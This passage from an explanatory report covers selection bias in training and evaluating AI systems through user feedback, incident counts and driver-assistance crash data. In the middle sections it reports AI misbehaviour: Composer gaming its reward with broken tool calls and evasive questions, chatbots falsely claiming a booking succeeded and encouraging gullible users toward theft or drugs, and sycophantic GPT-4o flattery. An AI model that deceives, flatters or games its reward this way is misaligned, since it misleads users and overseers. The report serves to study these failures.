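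They also derive roughly how many people the test needs in each group. With s for the sum of the two event rates and d for the difference between them, the formula for the usual 5% significance level is

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

If 40% of people have the event after one prediction and 24% after the other, a test with about 65 people per group has roughly an even chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 5% and 4%, the same chance takes about 3,300 people per group. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many people in either case. When the rates were nearly equal in the researchers' simulations, 10,000 people per group were not enough. A negative result from a small test therefore doesn't show that predictions have no effect.

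The simple version of the test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If false alarms harm some patients and correct alarms help others, the two effects could cancel out in the average. Random predictions are also much harder to justify in a hospital than for film recommendations, because staff would receive alerts about healthy patients and none about some who are in danger. Withholding a real model's output from randomly chosen patients avoids the false alarms that random predictions create, but those patients may go without a useful warning.

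## Training on what people accepted

Companies use records of people's responses to an AI system both to judge it and to train the next version. Selection in those records therefore distorts measurements of the current system and changes what the next one recommends.

### How reactions become rewards

Companies can't afford to have experts check millions of recommendations, but users constantly react to them for free. Companies can turn these reactions into training data in several ways.

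| Reaction | How a company can train on it |
|---|---|
| Acceptance or rejection | Give the model a positive reward when the user accepts and a negative one when the user rejects |
| Edits | Reward output that the user keeps, or train the model to produce the user's corrected version |
| Ratings | Train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers users will like, and use its predictions as rewards |
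| Follow-up messages | Have a language model classify the user's next message as praise or complaint, and make similar answers more or less likely |

These reactions have four separate faults as a guide to what a model should do.

Rejected recommendations do not reveal the right answer. When a programmer dismisses a suggested line of code, the model can learn to avoid that line, but thousands of other lines would also have been wrong. An edit or a complaint is more informative, if the user makes one.

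Recommendations that nobody sees produce no feedback, so a model learns mainly about the kinds of recommendation it already makes.

Training a model on what people accepted rewards it for output that looks right to them, even when it's wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users who asked a chatbot to book tickets. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and users tended to give the chatbot bad ratings if it mentioned the error. After training on these ratings, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

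The users who respond are not typical. On Meta's chatbot, users can mark a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that only about 0.1% of messages get one, and that these cluster in areas such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

### A mistake that no later round corrects

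Suppose a code assistant makes a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance at more than 25%, as in the simplified version of Cursor Tab's reward. Developers would accept 50% of its suggestions for Python code and 40% for database queries. In the first round, a small group of testers sees every suggestion and happens to accept only 2 of the 10 for queries. A result that low has about a one in six chance.

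| | Python suggestions shown | Accepted | Opportunities to suggest a query | Query suggestions shown | Accepted | Estimated chance of acceptance for queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, testers | 100 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Round 2, all users | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Round 3, all users | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The estimate of 20% is wrong, but the assistant no longer makes the suggestions that would correct it. Developers miss about 400 useful suggestions each round. Meanwhile, the overall acceptance rate has risen from 47% to 50%, so the company has little reason to look for a problem.

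More data would have corrected the opposite mistake. If the testers had accepted 7 of the 10, the assistant would have kept suggesting queries, and a thousand more reactions would have brought its estimate down to about 40%. Errors that make a model suggest too little therefore tend to last longer than errors that make it suggest too much. Similarly, when a judge jails a defendant, no one learns how the defendant would have behaved if released, except that here the model's own decision hides the outcome.

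Real models generalise, so reactions to Python suggestions could also shift the estimate for queries. Generalising might lead the model to resume suggesting queries, or to stop suggesting other kinds of code as well.

### Cursor's Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on the reactions of real users. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, but Cursor finds users much harder to simulate than computers.

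In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Because the cycle is short, the model learns almost entirely from reactions to its current behaviour. Learning from reactions to older versions would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

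Cursor reports these results from A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, for Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but they are small, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first measure would also rise if Composer attempted fewer risky edits, just as an acceptance rate rises when a code assistant hides the suggestions users are most likely to reject. The post doesn't report how often Composer made edits during these tests, but it describes a period when Composer learned to avoid making edits.

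#### Broken tool calls

Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

A model can learn this even though it doesn't learn directly from the discarded examples. Suppose that on very hard tasks it makes a real attempt 98% of the time and a broken call the other 2%. Training penalises the failed attempts but not the broken calls. If each round of training halves the odds of a real attempt, the share of broken calls rises from 2% to 4%, then 8%, then 14%.

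Under the discarding rule, a simple success rate would also have hidden the problem. If the model succeeds on 54 of 60 easy tasks and 8 of 40 hard ones, its success rate is 62%. If it breaks the call on all 40 hard tasks and the company discards those examples, the rate rises to 90%.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples, so that making a broken call no longer avoided the penalty for failure.

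#### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when an instruction is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing. Without a correction, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, though the post doesn't give the new formula.

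Cursor Tab also gets a reward of zero when it shows nothing. The rule works as intended there because a programmer who gets no suggestion loses little and just keeps typing, whereas someone who has given Composer a task is still waiting for the code.

In both failures, a rule about which cases to count let the model keep some cases out of the count. Cursor argues that this is harder to get away with when training on real users, because people trying to get work done will object, and each attempt becomes a bug report. The argument is convincing for an agent that stops editing code, but less so for code that works at first and contains a hidden security flaw, since the user has nothing to object to yet. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge finished work.

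### Chat assistants

Programmers can learn from a failed test that the code they accepted was wrong. People who ask a chatbot for advice often have no such check, so their ratings depend more on how the answer makes them feel.

#### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million chatbot responses, 100,000 of which had received a heart. They then trained versions of a Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart, varying how much the heart reward counted. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

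| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received, compared with no weight | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | | −4% | −16% |

Training on hearts taught the model to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The heavily weighted version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

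The 28% increase is real, but it means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. It provides little information about the other 99.9% of messages, which received no hearts. The reward model also tended to give low scores to proper refusals of harmful requests, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

The reward model predicted users' reactions very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using it to screen new versions only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

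#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

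Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and started restoring the old version on Monday.

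The trial with users was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to earn good ratings is likely to do well on them. The expert testers' doubts were more independent evidence, and OpenAI now thinks it was wrong to override them. It has since added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

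OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition for when a reward of this kind will increase it. To a first approximation, the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the reward. If A = 1 when an answer agrees and r is the reward,

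Cov(A, r) = P(A = 1) × P(A = 0) × (average r when the answer agrees − average r when it does not)

Training makes the model more agreeable if agreeing answers receive higher rewards on average, even if raters prefer some honest answers to flattering ones. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

However, ratings are probably not the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from published datasets,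 so the study doesn't test what happens when a company adds live ratings from its own users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that studies disagree partly because of how they measure sycophancy. A model may change its answer under pressure because it gives the user's opinion a lot of weight, or because it was already unsure of the answer.

Even a small group of users can teach a model bad behaviour. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users told a chatbot that they were tempted by things such as drugs or theft. Only 2% of these users were gullible and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. This would barely show in an average over all users. The users were simulated and the researchers designed their feedback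 to be exploitable, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

#### What users write next

Most users never rate a response, but many reveal what they think of it in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and very little of it was positive.

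Users' praise did not reliably indicate quality. In two large sets of conversations, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one set, many of these prompts came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. In the other, users who gave praise had written better prompts than average, so what praise indicates depends on who uses the service.

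The researchers then trained two small models, both now very old, to give more answers like those that users praised and fewer like those they criticised. One model improved. The other scored about the same on a test of short questions and worse on a test of harder ones. The automatic classifier that supplied the labels may partly explain the poor result. When the researchers checked it on fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

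Unlike a rejection, a complaint can also describe what was wrong with an answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained the small models on the rewrites. Rewrites that used the complaint worked better in three of four comparisons on the short questions, but worse in all four on the harder ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the view that such feedback is too noisy to use. They found that revisions based on a user's feedback fixed the problem significantly more often than revisions without it, but language model judges often preferred the version that still had the problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi also used a language model to score their tests, so they may have underestimated the value of complaints. But their test questions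 did not come from the users who had complained, and fixing one user's problem doesn't guarantee better answers for others.

### Models trained on the outputs people pick

Image generators often offer several versions of a picture, and users keep the one they like best. The kept pictures spread online, and some end up in the training data of later models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if this cycle continues.

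In their model, a generator produces K outputs at a time, and a user picks one. Each output x has an appeal r(x), and the chance of picking it is e^r(x) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all K outputs. The next generator learns only from the picks. They prove that after each round

average of e^r (new) ≥ average of e^r (old) + (K − 1)/K × variance of e^r (old) / e^r*

where r* is the highest appeal that the first generator could produce. The average keeps rising until it reaches this maximum, and the variance falls to zero. The proof assumes that each generator learns its training data perfectly and that users' tastes stay the same.

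The theorem means that picking favourites is enough to optimise a model for users' taste, even if nobody intends this, and that all but the most appealing outputs disappear. For example, suppose a generator makes equal numbers of photographs and drawings, and users see two pictures at a time. When they see one of each, they pick the photograph 60% of the time. If p is the share of photographs, their share in the next round is p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6.

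| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 89% |

Users still choose the drawing in 40% of mixed pairs, but after ten rounds only 11% of the pictures are drawings, and eventually there are none. The generator also can't produce anything better than the best pictures it could already make, because users can only pick from what it shows them.

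Ferbach and colleagues tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the chooser favoured images that looked like aeroplanes, the generator ended up making almost nothing else. When it favoured images that a classifier could label with confidence, the proportions of the classes also became more and more unequal, even though the chooser wasn't selecting for any particular class, because some classes are easier to recognise.

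In the experiment, making two-thirds of each training set real data kept the classes roughly equal, and the average appeal still rose. In the example with photographs and drawings, if half of the training data is a fixed, equal mix of the two, the share of photographs settles at about 55%.

People's tastes can also adapt to what they see, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the model. If the generator learns only from users' picks, an output with a large enough head start can displace all others, and users come to prefer it. The final result is then weak evidence of what users originally wanted. With enough outside data in every round, the system reaches the same final state wherever it starts.

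### Correcting the training data

#### Reweighting by the chance of being shown

If a system shows some kinds of recommendation more often than others, an analyst can give the rarely shown ones more weight. With N for the number of cases, shown or not, e for the probability that the system showed a recommendation in a given case, and y = 1 if the user accepted it,

estimated acceptance rate over all cases = (sum of y / e over the cases shown) / N

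This is inverse propensity weighting, the method the German mammography researchers decided against, except that the weights here are based on the chance of being shown instead of the chance of being read with AI.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Probability of showing a recommendation | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Recommendations shown | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
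| Accepted | 540 | 20 | 560 |
| Accepted, after reweighting | 600 | 200 | 800 |

The raw acceptance rate is 56% (560 of 1,000). The reweighted rate is 40% (800 of 2,000), the rate the company would see if it showed a recommendation for every request. The company can use the same weights in training, so that each hard request counts nine times as much as an easy one.

If the system never shows a recommendation for hard requests, the method fails without warning. The formula treats the missing acceptances as zero and gives 600 / 2,000, or 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. If the system shows one hard recommendation in a thousand, the estimate is little better, because it is 80% if the user accepts that recommendation and 30% if not.

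The method also requires the company to know the probabilities. A company can record how often its own system shows something, but it doesn't control who leaves a rating. Suppose users like 800 of 1,000 answers. If 2% of the pleased users click thumbs-up and 10% of the displeased ones click thumbs-down, the company gets 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so only 44% are positive. Dividing each count by its response rate recovers the correct 80%. But the company would get the same 36 ratings if users liked only 400 of the answers and 4% of the pleased users and about 3% of the displeased ones responded.

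An analyst can't tell which is true from the ratings alone and needs other information. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) uses a statistical model that starts from rough assumptions about how often users click thumbs-up and how much more often they click thumbs-down. On a public dataset with simulated selection, its estimates of overall quality were within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth. That may be accurate enough to catch a serious problem, but not to choose between two similar models.

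#### Exploration

A company can keep the probabilities above zero through exploration, which means showing some recommendations that its model would hold back. In the database query example, suppose that in round 2 the assistant makes a suggestion in a random 5% of the 1,000 opportunities. Developers accept about 20 of the 50. Adding the testers' reactions brings the total to 22 of 60, or 37%, so the assistant starts suggesting queries again.

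The company risks little by exploring here. If the estimate of 20% had been right, each extra suggestion would have had an expected reward of −0.05, for a total of −2.5. Because the estimate was wrong, the company gains 0.15 for each of the 1,000 suggestions it can now make, or 150 in every later round. Exploring can do much more harm in other settings. A lender that explores has to make some loans it expects to lose money on, and a hospital can't recommend doubtful treatments to see how they turn out.

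Exploration also doesn't correct rewards for answers that only look right. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot found its dishonest answers through ordinary random variation in what it wrote. They expect a training method with better exploration to make the manipulation more effective.

#### Keeping the cases without a response

Cursor's experience with broken tool calls shows the danger of discarding cases, but a company that keeps them has to decide how to label them. Meta labelled every message without a heart as a 0, its method's label for negative feedback, even though most users who are happy with an answer don't leave a heart.

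*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats satisfaction and the tendency to react as separate things. People who ask factual questions often copy a good answer into a document, for example, but people who are just chatting rarely copy anything. If only satisfied users react,

P(reaction) = P(satisfied) × P(reaction | satisfied)

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, both when they ask a factual question and when they chat. Satisfied users copy the answer 50% of the time after a factual question and 1% of the time in a chat. The reaction rates are then 40% and 0.8%, although the answers are equally good. To correct for this, the company needs to estimate how readily people react in each situation, which is as hard as estimating the response rates for ratings.

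Developers can avoid part of the problem by including training examples where the right answer is to do nothing. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a training set of 65,914 examples, of which 13,749 (21%) call for no edit. In some of these, the programmer's intention was too unclear for a useful suggestion. The reward depends on passing validation checks rather than on user acceptance, so the model can learn when to make no suggestion without being rewarded for withholding one in every difficult case.

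#### Advice for people who follow only some of it

A developer can also take people's selective use as given and choose recommendations that work well in spite of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study decisions that come in sequence, where one step affects the next. In their model, a person follows the advice with probability θ at each step and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

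actual behaviour = θ × recommended behaviour + (1 − θ) × usual behaviour

Suppose 80% of patients recover with the usual treatment. A new drug raises this to 90% if the doctor adjusts the dose a week later, but only 40% recover if the doctor doesn't. Doctors who are new to the drug adjust the dose only when they follow the AI's advice to do so. If they follow each recommendation 70% of the time, the results for 100 patients are as follows.

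| | Patients | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, dose adjusted | 49 | 44.1 |
| New drug, dose not adjusted | 21 | 8.4 |
| Usual treatment | 30 | 24.0 |
| Total | 100 | 76.5 |

The AI recommends the best possible treatment, yet fewer patients recover than the 80 who would have recovered without its advice. Recommending the drug helps only if doctors follow the advice more than 80% of the time. Below that, the AI should recommend the usual treatment.

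Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that advice that ignores partial adherence can be arbitrarily worse than no advice. They also show how to compute the best advice for any given adherence rate θ, which never does worse than people's usual behaviour if θ and the rest of the model are correct. In a simulated machine-repair problem where the operator's habit was never to repair, advice that assumed full adherence performed up to 13.34% worse than advice that allowed for partial adherence. Assuming full adherence caused no loss when operators followed the advice at least 88% of the time. When decisions don't affect one another, as with one-off treatments for unrelated patients, the best advice is the same whatever θ is.

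The model assumes that departures from the advice are unrelated to whether the advice is right. A doctor who overrides a recommendation because of information the AI lacks will do better than the model predicts. Using the model also requires an estimate of θ, and an override log is a poor source for one because dismissed advice can still change treatment, as the kidney-disease alert described earlier did for some patients.

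Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite an example from Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended a box size for each order and workers sometimes chose a different one. Researchers changed the recommendation when they estimated that workers were more than 50% likely to override it. Departures from the advice fell by 19.3%, and packing time also fell, by 4.5%.

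## What incident counts leave out

When a person overrides a bad recommendation in time, there is usually nothing to report. Incident counts therefore cover mostly the failures that got past the people using the AI. The number of reported incidents is a product of five quantities:

reported incidents = N × f × (1 − c) × h × r

The number of reported incidents is, by definition, N × f × (1 − c) × h × r, where N is the number of uses, f is the share of uses in which the AI fails, c is the share of those failures that a person catches, h is the share of uncaught failures that cause harm, and r is the share of harmful failures that someone reports. An incident count gives only the product, and very different systems can have the same product.

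Suppose people use two systems a million times each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 (1 in 100) | 1,000 (1 in 1,000) |
| Share caught by a person | 99% | 90% |
| Uncaught failures | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful failures, if 10% cause harm | 10 | 10 |
| Reported incidents, if people report half | 5 | 5 |
| Uncaught failures without a human check | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The two systems have the same incident record, although A fails ten times as often as B. If a company removed the human check, uncaught failures would rise a hundredfold for A and tenfold for B. The company could not have told from the incident counts that A was the riskier choice.

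*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses a similar formula for expected loss. It multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and by the average severity of that harm. Adding severity is useful because a wrong refund and a death each add one to an incident count.

Their main example also shows that the separate factors are hard to infer from one outcome. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software update. Srivastava and Sah infer that the update had a 98% chance of failing, assuming that a failure had a 90% chance of causing harm and that $500 million was at stake. If they had assumed that $1 billion was at stake, the same calculation would have given 49%.

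### Driver assistance

Drivers affect almost every factor in the formula. They choose when to switch on the assistance (selection into use), and they take over when it makes a mistake. The systems discussed here are Level 2 on the industry's automation scale, which means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene.

#### Autopilot and road type

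In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes with and without Autopilot, its Level 2 system. From July 2018 to March 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot was on average 43% lower than the rate for Teslas with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of this difference came from the roads people drove on. (The paper's abstract describes a comparison of Level 3 with Level 2, but the analysis compares Autopilot with manual driving supported by active safety features.)

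An earlier study of a small group of cars, nearly all Teslas, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In a large US study that recorded people's everyday driving, there were 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures imply 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If F is the rate on freeways, then

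0.93 × F + 0.07 × 2.01 × F = 23.9

which gives 22.3 crashes on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. The everyday driving study had 28% of its miles on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The manual rate barely changes, because manual driving already had a similar mix of roads.

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot, reported | Manual, reported | Autopilot, adjusted | Manual, adjusted |
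|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2019 | 30.6 | 45.7 | 49.4 | 46.3 |
| January to March 2020 | 21.4 | 50.3 | 34.5 | 51.0 |
| January to March 2021 | 23.9 | 48.8 | 38.6 | 49.5 |

Over all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%. In two quarters, Autopilot's adjusted rate was higher than the manual rate.

The 10% figure also depends heavily on how much more common crashes are off freeways. If they were 2.3 times as common instead of 2.01, the advantage would disappear, and at 1.5 times it would be about 26%. Goodall took the ratio from crashes serious enough to report to the police, while Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, which are much rarer. In the everyday driving study, airbag crashes were about as common on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) as elsewhere (26), and with that ratio the adjustment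 wouldn't reduce Autopilot's advantage at all. But those rates come from only about nine crashes, too few to rely on. Road type may therefore explain most of the 43% or much less of it.

Goodall estimated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the reported crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment matters for comparisons with the general public because few of these owners are in the youngest and riskiest age group.

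#### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's newer Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also works on city streets. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, compares Teslas using the system with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. It reports that major collisions were 40% to 69% less common with the system, depending on the class of road. Comparing cars on the same class of road removes much of the problem that Goodall found.

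Tesla acknowledges that its comparisons do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It says these factors could influence when drivers engage the system, "introducing potential selection effects", and that the results are associations rather than causal estimates.

Suppose, as an invented example, that crashes on one class of road are four times as common per mile in difficult conditions as in easy ones. Suppose also that 90% of miles driven with the system are in easy conditions, compared with 60% of manual miles. Even if the system has no effect on safety, its crash rate will be 41% lower than the manual rate. A gap of 69% is harder to explain by driving conditions alone, because drivers would have to use the system only in easy conditions and do about three-quarters of their manual driving in difficult ones.

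Tesla has also tested the system on fixed routes in six European cities and recorded the weather and time of day. It reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests of situations such as roundabouts and crossings. Tesla describes these tests as structured validation. They avoid the problem of drivers choosing when to use the system, but they do not show how it performs across Tesla's whole fleet.

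Tesla's public claims have gone further than this evidence. According to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), a Reuters examination in May found that Elon Musk and other Tesla leaders were increasingly citing statistics that they say prove the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Researchers told Reuters that Tesla was comparing crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with a national crash rate that includes much milder ones. They also objected that the average US vehicle is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, reports that Tesla also told regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands that cars using the system travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver.

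Comparing crashes of different severity can badly distort the result. In Goodall's data from the everyday driving study, people had 27 airbag crashes per 100 million miles, and 668 crashes that were at least serious enough to report to the police. Someone who used the first rate for one group of drivers and the second for another would conclude that the first group was about 25 times safer, even if both were equally safe. The comparison between Teslas in *Article 39* largely avoids this problem.

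In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to ask whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying crash data. They also urged it to strengthen its reporting requirements. The agency said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not respond to Reuters's request for comment.

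In its submission to European regulators, Tesla argues that the driver's ability to take over is part of the system's safety, so the system shouldn't be judged only by how well the software carries out manoeuvres. This is a fair point about the product people use today, because the safety of others on the road depends on how the car and driver perform together. Because the crash rate reflects both, it can't show how safe the software would be without the driver, just as system A's incident record can't show what would happen without a human check.

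#### What a takeover means

Cars can record when drivers take over, which could help to separate f from c. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected video and vehicle data for 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They analyzed only the 6,206 (38%) in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In most of the others, the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop for something like a red light, or the situation was unclear. Counting every takeover as a caught failure would greatly overestimate how often the system fails. Even some of the 6,206 may have happened because the driver was cautious, not because the system made a mistake.

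Takeovers also make it harder to decide which crashes to attribute to the system, because the greatest danger often comes when the driver is already in control. In 2,031 of the reviewed cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the car came closer to a collision, measured by the time left before impact, in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before.

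In the reports Goodall studied, Tesla included crashes in which Autopilot had switched off less than five seconds before impact. Federal reporting rules for more highly automated vehicles use a 30-second window. A longer window includes more crashes that the system helped cause, but also more unrelated ones.

### Driverless fleets

A driverless taxi has no driver to choose when to use the automation or to correct its mistakes, and its operator knows how far it has driven. A 2026 analysis cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had a police-reportable crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Drivers' choices about when to engage the system can't explain this result.

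Some selection remains because the company decides where and in what conditions its cars operate. Lin and colleagues point out that a result for one set of roads and conditions does not automatically apply to others. They also warn against ranking companies by the disengagement reports California collected from those testing automated vehicles, because the companies tested different vehicles on different routes.

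Few operators publish their mileage, so Jang compares the kinds of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have rather than their crash rates. Jang also identifies several problems with the federal data that would affect other comparisons.

Operators must report crashes that are too minor for most people to report to the police. Of 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, between 12% and 36% were serious enough for a fair comparison with police data, depending on the definition.

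Counting a crash as serious because a vehicle was towed also makes automated vehicles' crashes look more serious than they are, since operators tow cars that are only slightly damaged but can't resume driving themselves. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Damage alone would produce the opposite pattern, because the automated vehicle is more often the stationary one that gets hit.

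Empty cars make driverless crashes look less severe because they have no passengers who could be hurt. About half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Jang compared driverless crashes with human ones and found that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

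Operators also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to judge from these descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police. Among crashes where a separate field in the report listed a police agency, the model judged 46% not reportable because the description left out the police involvement.

### AI incident databases

Most AI systems have neither a reliable measure of use nor a legal duty to report incidents to the public. Researchers rely instead on public databases, which mostly collect news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and an entry in a database:

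1. The harm happens and is possible to detect.
2. Someone recognises that AI was involved.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Differences at each filter compound. If 80% of one kind of harm passes each of six filters, 26% ends up in the database. If 50% of another kind passes each one, only 1.6% does. Even if both kinds were equally common, the first would appear about 17 times as often.

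Mengesha and colleagues expect a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user to enter incident counts easily, especially if it goes viral. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is much less likely to be counted. The people it harms may not know that a model was responsible, and journalists may never write about it.

The evidence for this bias comes mainly from how the databases find incidents. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, and 84% of its 5,866 submissions came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors send in articles they happen to read, although some also search for incidents or translate foreign coverage. Classifying harms as likely or unlikely to appear in the databases is a reasoned judgement. Measuring the bias would require an independent count of the harms, which rarely exists.

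Databases can also count one incident several times. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news automatically and groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event may count as a new incident. It listed 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database listed 1,460. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues screened the OECD's records for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents that were in neither of the other two databases they used.

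Companies seldom disclose incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues could check what the companies involved in 1,901 incidents had told the US securities regulator before and afterwards. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This low share is not surprising, because they had to disclose only risks that matter to investors, but it means the public record depends heavily on outsiders noticing problems.

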